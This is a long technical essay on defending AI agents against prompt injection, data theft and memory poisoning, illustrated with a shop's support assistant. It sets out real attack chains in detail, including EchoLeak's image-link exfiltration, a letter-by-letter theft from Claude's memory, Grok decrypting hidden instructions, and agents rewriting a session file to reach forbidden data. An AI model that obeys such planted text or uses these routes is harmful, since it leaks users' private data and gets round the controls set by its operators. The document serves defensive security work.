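In 2025, a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub let agents work in all of a user's repositories, public and private, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the security company staged with demonstration repositories. An attacker posts an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, which anyone may do. When the owner later asks an agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads the planted text, fetches data from the private repositories and publishes it in the public one. In the demonstration, the published data included the owner's salary and plans to move abroad. Every tool worked as designed, but nothing limited which repositories a single session could touch. Invariant Labs proposes a limit of one repository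 per session.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar problem with the database service Supabase, using a scenario from the company General Analysis. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant connects with a credential that bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each user may see. Instructions in one ticket cause the assistant to read private data and write it back into the ticket, where the attacker can see it. A credential that could only list tickets would prevent this.

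Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responds that no customer has reported a leak this way, but agrees that the risk is real. The company tried wrapping query results in warnings and using classifiers to spot dangerous content, and found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It now advises developers never to connect agents to production data. The shop can't follow that advice because its assistant's purpose is to answer questions about live orders.

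The third attack, in 2026, reached real users. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used a bot to sort incoming issues. Willison's *Clinejection* (2026) says the bot could run shell commands and write files whenever anyone opened an issue, and that the issue's title went straight into its prompt. A researcher disclosed the weakness on February 9. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says somebody exploited it eight days later to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The attack combined prompt injection with known weaknesses in the build system and credential handling. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the altered version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent, but no malicious code. The bot had far more power than it needed to sort issues, which required reading them and attaching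 labels but not using a shell.

### The case for assuming a hijacked model

A better model might have refused in all three cases. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) argue that security should not depend on the model refusing. One reason is that the context mixes instructions with data. Another is that testing cannot rule out failure, since passing any number of trials only limits the likely failure rate. So, like David C, they assume that the attacker controls every tool call, and they require other people's data to stay safe anyway.

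The experiment uses hotel-management software. An agent works for someone who is entitled to see three hotels' data but is working on only one. The booking tool takes a hotel number, and the server checks that the user is entitled to see that hotel's data, as a competent developer would ensure. The researchers asked for another hotel's figures under a plausible business pretext. The models tried to fetch the data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it all 26 times.

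It would have been hard to predict which models would do this. Claude Opus 5 resisted all 26 blatant injections but fetched the other hotel's data in all 18 trials with the polite request. An older, smaller GPT model obeyed all 18 messages posing as system directives but ignored all 18 injections hidden in returned data. Three newer GPT models refused every request for another hotel's data.

A user who is entitled to see data for three hotels may well want to compare them, so fetching that data in response to the polite request is hardly a breach. But the server would have handled an attacker's request the same way, because it checks whether the user may ever see the data, not whether the current task needs it.

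### Narrower tools and credentials

Baig and colleagues' solution removes the hotel number from the tool's arguments. The server takes the hotel from the session, so the model cannot specify another one. In 56 trials with the polite request, no call for another hotel's data got through the tool. The agents still obtained the data in 12 trials, because they could also run shell commands and they rewrote the file that recorded which hotel was in use. Eleven of those 12 trials used Gemini. In the researchers' real deployment, a cryptographically signed login token lists the permitted hotels, and the agent cannot forge it.

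A written instruction never to fetch another hotel's data also worked in all 33 trials with the polite request. However, the researchers tried it only on Claude and the newer GPT models, not on Gemini or the older GPT model, which had obeyed every fake system directive.

Removing the argument means that a user who really wants a comparison has to switch hotels before the system can complete the task. It can also slow the system down, because when a user is entitled to several hotels, some ways of writing the filter stop the database from using its index properly. One query took 5.8 seconds with such a filter and 0.1 seconds with a better one. The shop largely avoids this problem because each ticket belongs to one customer, and a database can filter on a single value quickly.

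The shop can narrow its tools in the same way. The lookup tool should return only the customer's own orders, and it should identify the customer by their login because the sender's address on an email can be forged. The email tool should only send replies and have no recipient field, though a link in a reply could still carry data out. The filter also has to cover every table that a query touches. In one pair of linked tables in the hotel database, 15.7% of bookings were linked to a customer record created by another hotel, so a query restricted to one hotel's bookings could still reveal another's customers.

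Developers who use ready-made connectors still have to decide which tool calls may run. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the protocol's July 2026 revision leaves more security enforcement to the developers who build on it.

### Tying authority to the request

An agent with the right to export records doesn't need it when the user has asked for a summary. The gateway designed by Zhu and Wang narrows the agent's authority for each request:

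1. It takes the authenticated user's message and leaves out attachments, retrieved documents and memory.
2. It turns the message into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action and their limits.
3. It hides any tool that the certificate doesn't cover.
4. It compares each proposed call with the certificate and with the organisation's standing permissions. The certificate can reduce those permissions but never extend them.

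A request to create an entry for 23.50 therefore doesn't permit an entry for 2,350. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate covers only the search. The gateway issues another for the deletion after the user picks the record.

Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials with real models, and no unsafe action went through. The gateway did accept authority beyond the user's request at rates of 9% to 27%, but only as drafts that did not execute, which still take up reviewers' time. Deriving the certificate more strictly removed these drafts but substantially reduced the number of tasks completed.

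This control would protect the shop against the gift message. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the certificate covers only order lookup and a reply, so hidden instructions cannot trigger a refund. The control does little against the customer with the coffee machine, because asking for a refund produces a certificate that permits one. The program still has to check whether the customer is entitled to the money.

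### Checking the arguments outside the model

The most direct check is ordinary code that inspects each call before it runs. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* compares four versions. An allow-list checks only the tool's name. Simple argument checks also look at values such as the recipient, and hardened checks are designed to catch common tricks, such as adding an extra recipient to a permitted one. Task-bound permissions allow only what the user's request authorises, and are combined with a rule against sending confidential data out.

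The study first counted how many of 33 attack variants each version would let through. It then simulated a fully hijacked model that tried every variant on 13 tasks. Severe actions include changing a configuration, running a shell command and sending out confidential data.

| Check | Variants let through, of 33 | Attack success with a hijacked model | Severe actions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
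| Allow-list | 27 | 92% | 62% | 98% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 92% | 62% | 96% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 62% | 8% | 98% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1 | 23% | 0% | 98% |

The simple checks block nine more variants than the allow-list, but an attacker who can keep trying does just as well against either. A partly effective check may therefore provide very little protection. The task-bound version doesn't reduce the number of completed tasks any more than the allow-list does, at least under this simulation's assumption that a fixed policy would fail to anticipate only 5% of legitimate actions.

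The study also ran two small real models through 156 attacks each. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, and the task-bound check let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. On the larger model, a detector combined with markings around untrusted text did better, with no successful attacks. But the attacks were fixed in advance, which favours a detector.

More argument checks won't stop the attacks that still succeed, because these attacks use permitted actions with harmful content, such as a false statement in a report or a fraudulent link in an email to an approved recipient.

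For a refund, the shop's program can check that:

- the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket;
- the amount, added to earlier refunds on the order, is no more than the customer paid;
- the money goes back to the original payment method;
- a damage claim includes a photo;
- any approval the refund relies on exists in the staff system, which customers cannot write to.

The coffee-machine refund fails the last two checks, whatever the customer wrote in the ticket. A customer who attaches a photo of somebody else's broken machine would pass all five, but that is ordinary fraud that could also fool a human agent. The checks also block refunds for honest customers whose cases the rules didn't foresee, such as someone who cannot take a photo, so those tickets have to go to staff.

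### Labels that follow the data

Taint tracking allows or blocks a tool call based on where the call's contents came from. The program gives every item that enters the context a provenance label, such as "untrusted" or "private". Anything the model produces after reading an item inherits that item's label. Before a sensitive tool runs, the program checks the call's labels against a rule, such as one that forbids untrusted text from influencing a payment. Taint tracking is a form of information-flow control, which restricts where data can travel within a system.

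In ordinary software, the code shows which inputs affect which outputs, but a model's next tool call could depend on anything in its context. A single untrusted sentence can therefore taint everything that follows, which security researchers call label creep. At the shop, every ticket begins with untrusted text, so simple taint tracking would flag every refund.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits label creep with a screener that picks out the passages relevant to the next call. The screener is either a second language model or a small network trained to estimate how strongly each passage influences the output. The program hides the other passages from the model, so only the labels on the remaining passages count. If the call would still break a rule, the program asks the user to confirm it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for agents with tools for banking, travel and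 messaging, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and lost about 2% of tasks.

Errors by the screener are less dangerous than they might seem. If it wrongly treats an injection as irrelevant, the model doesn't see the injection when choosing the next call. If it treats the injection as relevant, the label prompts a question to the user. The protection then depends on the user's answer, so it is weak if the user is in a hurry or is the attacker.

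*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a program rather than a model to decide which tool calls may run. The program stores fragments of each source and checks outgoing calls for them. It refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and it missed data when the values in a call had been rewritten. Language models often rephrase text, so matching copied fragments is a weak way to track data through them.

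The shop can get much of the benefit by labelling individual fields. The price and order number come from the shop's database, while the reason for the refund comes from the customer. The program can require the refund amount to come from a trusted field and let the customer's words influence only the explanation. Notes in memory should keep the label of the ticket they came from.

### Planning before reading

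If the agent makes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, an injection in that text arrives too late to change the plan. CaMeL, a system first described in 2025, works this way:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to run and how to pass results between them.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return the values the program asks for, such as a date or an address.
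3. Ordinary code runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

An injected email cannot add a step that forwards the mailbox, but it can make the quarantined model return a wrong address, which only the policy check in the third step can catch. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a larger loss than the 2% in Zhong and colleagues' tests, but CaMeL doesn't rely on a screener to decide which text matters.

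An agent cannot plan some tasks before it reads untrusted content. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to look up a cake recipe and buy any special ingredients. The recipe page is untrusted, yet it has to determine what the agent buys. Such tasks limit Baig and colleagues' approach. Removing the hotel number works because the task never requires another hotel, but an agent that cannot buy what the recipe lists cannot complete the task.

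Even for such tasks, it helps to assume that the model has been hijacked, because this shows which of the agent's permissions can still be limited. The agent could be allowed to buy only groceries, up to a spending limit, and to have them delivered only to the user's home. A malicious recipe could then waste some money on unwanted groceries but couldn't empty the user's account.

Customer support is the same kind of task, because the shop has to consider what the customer says happened before deciding on a refund. For common tickets, the shop can set the order of steps in advance. The customer chooses "damaged item" from a menu, and the program then looks up the order, checks for a photo and works out the refund. The model only has to understand the description and write the reply. Unusual tickets would go to staff or to an agent with fewer tools.

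### The Rule of Two

Companies that cannot redesign an agent this thoroughly may prefer a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

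Each of Meta's examples restricts one property. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it needs confirmation before it books or pays. A research agent reads the web and sends requests freely, so it runs in a browser with no private data. A coding agent can change internal systems, so it reads only material from approved authors. An agent's configuration may also change during a session. For instance, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

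Meta gives no measurements of how much protection the rule provides. The rule is useful as a quick test of a design, but only if the reviewer counts the properties correctly. Cline's bot read untrusted issues and could run commands. A reviewer who considered only the bot's job might have thought it had no access to anything sensitive, yet the attack on it ended with an unauthorised software release. Memory also complicates the count, because notes loaded from an old session can bring untrusted text into a new one.

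The shop's assistant has all three properties. It could give up access to orders when it answers general product questions, but most of its work requires all three. The narrowed tools and refund checks might count as the reliable validation that Meta requires. The shop will probably also want a person to approve larger refunds.

### Human approval

A program that requires human approval pauses a call, shows it to someone and runs it only if that person agrees. The approval should apply only to that exact call. Zhang and colleagues' design ties it to the session and to every argument, sets an expiry time and limits how many times it can be used. If the model changes the amount or recipient afterward, the call needs a new approval. The program also has to verify that the approval came from a person. Constantin reports that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, waited for a click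 before running certain built-in tasks but never checked that the click was real, so another browser extension could forge one.

People get tired of approving tool calls. In the GitHub attack, the software asked users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Supabase recommends manual approval but warns that users will tire of it and that an attacker may push the important part of a request off the screen.

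*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulates reviewer fatigue. The simulated reviewer initially caught 90% of harmful requests and became less reliable with each request. With no other check in place, a hijacked model that kept asking always got a severe action approved. Even when the reviewer never tired, the model succeeded 92.6% of the time. If a reviewer misses one harmful request in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The study therefore recommends an approval budget, which automatically refuses further requests after a set number.

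Approval works better when it follows the task-bound check. Asking a person to approve only the most severe actions added no protection, because the check had already blocked all the harmful ones. Asking about milder actions too, whenever the session had read untrusted text, reduced attack success from 23% to 9%. This lowered task completion by less than one percentage point but required 0.57 approvals per ordinary task. At 2,000 tickets a day, the shop would need 1,140 approvals. The study involved no real reviewers, so these figures depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave. Even if those assumptions are wrong, the workload is a problem, and the shop has to choose which calls a person should review.

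The reviewer's decision also depends on what the program shows them. The model's summary of the coffee-machine claim would repeat that a supervisor has approved it, so the program should instead show the price, the customer's earlier refunds, the photo if there is one, and any approval in the staff system. It can include the customer's explanation if it is clearly marked as the customer's.

### Setting the refund rule

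Suppose the shop makes 100 refunds a day, 80 of them under $100. If only refunds of $100 or more need staff approval, staff handle 20 a day, which takes an hour at three minutes each. Capping automatic refunds at 100 a day then keeps the worst daily loss from them under $10,000, even if an attacker controls the model completely. The program has to enforce both limits and keep the count itself, because a hijacked model would ignore a limit in its instructions.

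The $100 limit should apply to the total refunded on an order. Otherwise, a hijacked model could refund the $480 coffee machine in five payments of $96 without a person seeing any of them.

To see what a tighter rule would cost, suppose that 50 of the 80 smaller refunds are under $50.

| Rule | Approvals a day | Staff time a day | Worst daily loss from automatic refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals and no cap | 0 | None | No limit on the total |
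| Approve $100 and over, cap of 100 | 20 | 1 hour | Under $10,000 |
| Approve $100 and over, cap of 80 | About 24 | 1.2 hours | Under $8,000 |
| Approve $50 and over, cap of 100 | 50 | 2.5 hours | Under $5,000 |
| Approve every refund | 100 | 5 hours | None |

Lowering the threshold to $50 halves the worst loss but adds an hour and a half of work a day, or about 550 hours a year. In a normal year, with the 15 successful attacks estimated earlier, it would save little, because the loss is under $1,500 with a $100 threshold and under $750 with a $50 one. The extra work makes sense only if the shop could not absorb a $10,000 loss in one day.

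If the shop lowered the cap to 80, the normal number of small refunds, it would exceed the cap on almost half of all days and some honest customers would have to wait, even though the change would add only about four approvals a day on average. If refund requests arrive independently of one another, the shop would exceed a cap of 100 on only about five days a year. It would do so more often in the week after a big sale, and might raise the cap for that week in advance. An attacker could also use up the cap to delay everyone else's refunds, so the shop should limit automatic refunds per customer as well.

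Requiring approval for every refund removes the automatic losses, but it gives staff five times as many requests to read, and they may start approving them without looking. Larger refunds carry some of this risk under any of the rules. If an attacker submits 20 false claims of $500 in a day and staff miss one in ten, the shop loses another $1,000 on average. An approval budget limits this loss too, but claims beyond the budget should wait until the next day rather than be rejected, because some will be honest.

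## Keeping conversation history and user data from leaking

The refund checks don't protect private data, because an attacker can steal it without any tool call that looks risky, for example through an ordinary reply that contains an image.

### What there is to steal

An attacker who hijacks the model can reach whatever is in the context and whatever the tools can add to it.

| Material | Where the shop keeps it | What it could give away |
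|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's code | Refund rules, tool descriptions, names of internal systems |
| Current conversation | Ticket system | One customer's problem, order and address, plus anything else they mentioned |
| Past conversations | Ticket archive | The same for every earlier ticket the assistant can search |
| Memory notes | Notes database | A short profile of each returning customer |
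| Retrieved documents and tool results | Knowledge base, order database | Unpublished policies, supplier terms, order histories |
| Credentials left in text | Any of the above | Access to other systems, without the assistant's help |

Credentials usually get into text by accident, when a customer pastes a password into a ticket or a developer pastes a key into the system prompt. Private details, by contrast, accumulate in conversations through normal use. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, notes that people tell chatbots personal stories to get better advice, so their histories come to contain their habits, preferences and secrets. Memory notes are especially convenient to steal because they summarise the important details in a few lines.

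### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Meta's Rule of Two is similar, but its third property covers agents that can either change things or communicate externally. Of those two abilities, external communication is the one that lets an attacker get the data out.

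Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. The shop's assistant has to read customers' messages and look up their orders, so its ability to send data out is the easiest to restrict. Willison lists 17 cases in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others between April 2023 and June 2025, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. These fixes leave the model as easy to hijack as before, so the next attacker only has to find another route.

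### The ways out

Most of the ways data can leak out work because a web address can carry data. Whoever writes an address can put any text after the site's name, including a customer's phone number. When a program requests that address, the phone number appears in the site's server log, even if the page doesn't exist.

A link in a reply can leak data only if the user clicks it, but browsers and many mail programs load images automatically, as Telegram did for the OpenClaw agent. Willison calls data theft through such images "Markdown exfiltration", after the simple markup that chatbots use to format their replies.

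An agent with a browsing tool can also request the address itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail account. Hidden text in an email directed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit an address containing that data. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected it.

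Data can also leak through the arguments passed to other tools. In the Supabase attack, the assistant wrote private data into a support ticket that the attacker could read. Messages can leak data too, and restricting the recipients may not prevent it. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker, including download links that gave access to the user's files.

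### EchoLeak: a theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders can't query it, but they can email an employee. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at the security company Aim used such an email to steal data.

1. The attacker sends a long email with sections on many common office topics and repeats the instructions in each section. Copilot is then likely to retrieve part of the email whatever the employee asks about.
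2. The instructions are phrased as if for the human recipient and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets them through.
3. The employee asks a question. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions to put the most sensitive item in the context into the address of an image.
4. Microsoft's filter removes external links and images from answers, but it recognises only one way of writing them. The attack uses another.
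5. The employee's browser loads images only from approved domains. The attacker's domain isn't approved, but a Teams service is, and it fetches any address passed to it. The browser contacts Teams, and Teams delivers the secret to the attacker's server.

The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and retrieved files. The email also directed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

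In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) say Aim found the problem in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. Microsoft reported no attacks on customers. Ravia believes no setting available to customers could have prevented an attack.

Blocking images from any address the model wrote would have stopped the attack, and so would removing the Teams service from the approved list. Both controls work even if the malicious email goes undetected. Reddy and Gujral also suggest tagging external content and telling the model not to obey instructions in it. This is weaker because, as Ye and colleagues found, models often judge a text's source by how it sounds, whatever its tag. Microsoft could instead keep external emails out of any context that holds confidential files, but then Copilot couldn't answer questions that need both.

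Attackers have exploited approved destinations since then. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports on SearchLeak, a 2026 attack that got data out of Copilot through a flaw in Bing. Bing's domains were on the approved list that Ravia published in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a theft of data from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, through Anthropic's own file service. An approved list can therefore still let data out if it includes a service that forwards requests or accepts uploads to anyone's account.

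### Claude's memory, one letter at a time

In July 2026, the developer Ayush Paul showed how a web page could steal personal details from Claude's memory. Claude wrote a daily summary of a user's recent conversations and added it to every new conversation. It could also search the full history. The attack extracted Paul's name, employer and home town, which is a common answer to a security question (Paul, 2026, *The Memory Heist*).

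Anthropic had anticipated the obvious way to do this, so Claude's web-reading tool couldn't open an address that the model had made up. It accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already read. When Paul asked Claude to visit an address ending in his name, the request failed.

Paul got around this with a site whose home page linked to a page for each letter of the alphabet. Each of those linked to pages that added another letter, and so on. The tool accepted every link because it appeared on a page Claude had read. The links Claude followed spelled out the data in the server's log, one character per request, so "ayush-paul" took ten requests.

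Simple injections worked unreliably on Claude, so Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop with a security check that required AI assistants to identify their users. Willison (2026) adds in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the site showed the check only to Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. According to Willison, Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it reads.

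That change would have broken the chain, but it also removes a useful ability, because Claude can no longer go from a table of contents to a chapter unless the user supplies the chapter's address or a search finds it. A limit on requests would have been less disruptive, but it would only have restricted how much the attacker could take, and some valuable secrets are short. Tencent's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* (2026) describes a reconstruction of the attack that targeted API keys, the passwords programs use to access online services. Tencent's pages used an alphabet of 37 characters, and a 40-character key would take 40 requests to extract.

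### Grok and the encrypted instructions

The security company Adversa AI found a simpler way to steal user data from Grok, xAI's assistant, and described it in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026). A user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted text, its key and a request to decrypt it. A filter that scans the page can't read the encrypted text. Grok runs code to decrypt it, and the attacker's instructions appear in the output. Adversa argues that Grok is more likely to follow instructions in this output than in text from a web page. Grok then adds the user's details to a web address on the attacker's server and opens it.

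The attack could reach the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt in the current conversation. Adversa's account doesn't describe any theft from earlier conversations, though its headline refers to "chat histories". Some of the user's details may have been in the context before the user typed anything. An earlier post, Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, notes that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location.

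The attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, according to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026). The sample is small, but an attacker with a popular page wouldn't need a high success rate. Adversa reported the problem on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and didn't answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on August 19.

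Anthropic's rule against made-up addresses would have stopped this theft, because the model wrote the address itself. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* quotes the researcher as saying that the theft doesn't work on Google's Gemini, whose code runner has no access to external websites. Adversa recommends asking the user to approve each new destination and showing the full address, or refusing the request if nobody is there to ask. But asking often would bring back the problem of users who approve everything.

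### How much the wording matters

These attacks all presented the theft as something routine, such as a security check or a decryption step. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much this wording matters. They gave an agent a secret token and a policy that allowed it to send the token to only one trusted site. The agent then had to summarise a web page containing an injection. The token was fake, and the tools only recorded what the agent tried to send.

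OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted all ten types of openly worded attack in 20 trials of each. Rahman and Kim then reworded the request for the same leak. When the page presented the token as a checksum that had to accompany the summary, or as a configuration value, the model sent it in every trial. Across eight rewordings, the average success rate was 40%. Paraphrases of the checksum version succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, and an attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance of success. Many pretexts still failed, including thirteen new ones that leaked nothing in 130 trials. The danger is that an attacker who finds one effective page can reuse it with little effort.

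The confidentiality policy reduced the success rate of the reworded attacks only from 38% to 32%. A stricter policy that also banned sending the token "in any form" reduced it to zero, but a version that listed specific forbidden behaviours without that phrase allowed 49% of attacks to succeed. An operator who relies on such a policy can't easily tell whether their wording will work.

Rahman and Kim also tested defences outside the instructions. The figures come from two different models, so the useful comparison is whether each defence stops the leak.

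| Defence | Model | Success of reworded attacks | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that looks for the token in outgoing data | GPT-4o | 0% with encodings it can decode, 100% with one it can't | Attackers can use a new encoding |
| Training to resist injections (SecAlign) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 32.5% | Stops standard injections but not this kind |
| Separate models for planning and reading | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0% | Completed 9 of 10 harmless tasks |
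| List of permitted destinations | Any | 0% | Blocks legitimate traffic to other sites |

The result for permitted destinations was zero because the program refuses every other site, whatever the model proposes. That would not hold if a permitted site forwarded requests, as the Teams service did. Each trial allowed only one action, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent can try again. Rahman and Kim recommend taint tracking for agents that must be able to contact any site.

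GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 attempts that used some of the same rewordings, although the researchers couldn't tell why. The results still show why a perfect score against openly worded attacks is poor evidence of safety, though they don't show how often a current assistant would leak.

### Putting less within reach

The shop can start by giving the model only the data each ticket requires. To answer a question about a late parcel, the assistant needs the parcel's status and expected date, not the customer's full address, past orders or gift message. Leaving out the gift message also removes a source of injections. This approach takes extra development work for each type of question and slows answers when a ticket turns out to need more data.

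The shop's own keys are already out of the model's reach, but secrets that customers type are harder to keep out. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* quotes instructions in Claude's system prompt never to store passwords or card numbers in memory. Those instructions are sensible, but they work only if the model follows them. The shop's program can remove card numbers before the model sees a message, because it can recognize them by checking their last digit, which is a checksum. About one in ten random numbers of the right length also passes this check, so the filter will sometimes delete an order or serial number that the assistant needed. Passwords have no fixed format, so the filter will miss many of them.

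The shop must also keep each customer's data separate from other customers'. The restricted lookup tool already does this for orders, but notes, past conversations and any search index built from them need the same restriction. Letting the assistant search old tickets for similar problems would bring other customers' conversations into the context. Staff can instead write up common solutions, without names, for the knowledge base. This takes staff time, and new problems will go unanswered until someone writes them up. The knowledge base should contain only what customers may see, since Du and colleagues cite several attacks that extract text from such databases just by querying the assistant.

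Separation doesn't protect a customer whose own ticket brings in the injection, so the shop also has to close the ways out.

### A system prompt that anyone can read

The system prompt is the easiest text to steal because it is in the context of every conversation, and a customer can ask for it. Researchers called this prompt leaking as early as 2022, according to Reddy and Gujral. Telling the model to keep the prompt secret does not reliably protect it. Adversa AI extracted Gemini's system prompt, including the line that forbade revealing it. Repeated attempts produced the same text, which matched what other researchers had published.

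The shop should therefore assume that customers and competitors will read its system prompt, and keep keys, staff names, customer data and unannounced discounts out of it. Disclosing that staff don't review refunds under $100, for example, would help a fraudster choose an amount. The program can enforce that limit without passing it to the model, though a customer could still discover it by trial and error.

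Moving rules into code takes work, though, and a model that hasn't been given a rule can't explain it and may promise something the program then refuses. The shop can limit these mistakes by including in the prompt the rules it would be willing to publish, such as the need for a photo. Anyone who reads the prompt will then learn little that isn't already on the returns page.

### Closing the exits

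The shop's assistant doesn't browse the web, and its email tool can only reply to the customer who wrote in, so the main remaining way for data to leak is through a link or an image in the reply.

The safest solution is to stop the model from writing web addresses. If a customer needs the returns page, the model outputs a short code for it, and the program inserts the address from a fixed list. The program builds parcel-tracking links from the order record in the same way. Before sending the reply, it removes every other address and all images and formatting. Addresses must be removed even from plain text, because many mail programs turn them into links.

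These restrictions make replies plainer and sometimes less helpful. The assistant can't link to a manufacturer's manual until someone adds it to the list, and a customer who asks about an address in their own message may get an answer with the address missing. Staff also have to check the pages on the list, because a page that redirects visitors to any address included in the link can leak data in the same way as the Teams service.

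The program should apply the same rules wherever someone reads the assistant's output, including the screens where staff review tickets. A staff member's browser can load a malicious image just as a customer's can. If the shop later adds a browsing tool, that tool will need its own list of sites, enforced on the server that makes the requests.

### Limiting how long conversations are kept

Old conversations are private, and they may also help an attacker write a better injection. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can read a conversation but not change it, and who later plants one message where the agent will read it. If the conversation mentions a failed payment, for example, the attacker can present a theft as a retry of that payment.

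On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's standard attack. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the rate rose from 40.8% to 87.3%. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of 67.4% for AgentDojo, but in its results table that number is the share of users' own tasks the agent completed.

Most of the improvement seems to come from more persuasive writing. In a separate comparison, rewritten attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time without details from the conversation and 44.6% with them. Under two of the five defences that Han and colleagues tried, the details slightly lowered the success rate. The conversations were simulated, and the researchers give no margins of error for this comparison. The evidence that a stolen conversation helps is therefore modest, though using one takes an attacker little effort.

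At 2,000 tickets a day, keeping conversations for two years leaves about 1.46 million of them within the assistant's reach. Keeping them for 90 days leaves 180,000, or 88% fewer. But a customer who returns after four months then has to explain the problem again, and the shop may need the old conversation to settle a warranty dispute. The shop can move older conversations to an archive that staff can search but the assistant can't. Prompt injection against the assistant then can't reach them, although someone who steals a staff password still could.

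Deleting a conversation doesn't delete what the system has copied from it. The shop also has to apply the time limit to memory notes, search indexes and backups, and to any private data in its logs. Han and colleagues point out that shortening retention still doesn't show whether something in a conversation justifies an action. If an attacker learns about a customer's failed refund and plants a request to send the money to a different account, the program still has to refuse, because refunds go only to the original payment method.

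## Keeping memory and reference documents from being corrupted

In memory poisoning, an attacker adds a false fact or a hostile instruction to the assistant's memory, and the program puts that text back into the context in later sessions. Shortening the retention period addresses a different harm by limiting what an attacker can read from old conversations.

Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel and says a manager has approved them for refunds without the usual checks. The assistant answers the question without using any sensitive tool, then saves the note "this customer is approved for refunds without checks" for next time.

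### How stored text turns hostile

The customer's sentence goes through five stages before it does any harm.

1. The model writes a note because the sentence looks worth keeping. Nothing has gone wrong yet, since a note that the customer claims to have an approval would be accurate.
2. The model summarises the ticket in a line or two and drops the words "the customer says". What remains reads like a decision by the shop.
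3. The program stores the note beside genuine ones, in the same format.
4. When the customer next writes in, the program retrieves the note and adds it to the context.
5. The model acts on the note by proposing a refund and giving the approval as the reason.

Closing the first ticket ends the session but leaves the note in the database. A filter on incoming messages won't catch the note later, because the customer's second message can be an ordinary refund request. If the assistant acts on the note, pays a refund and records it as made "under standing approval", the file holds two entries that seem to confirm each other.

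*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It finds more research on accumulating and retrieving this information than on governing or repairing it, and calls validation, the step that should follow writing to memory, "the missing gate".

Poisoned text reaches other people when they share a data store. The shop keeps separate notes for each customer, so the false note affects only one account, but a false sentence in the shared knowledge base can enter any customer's ticket.

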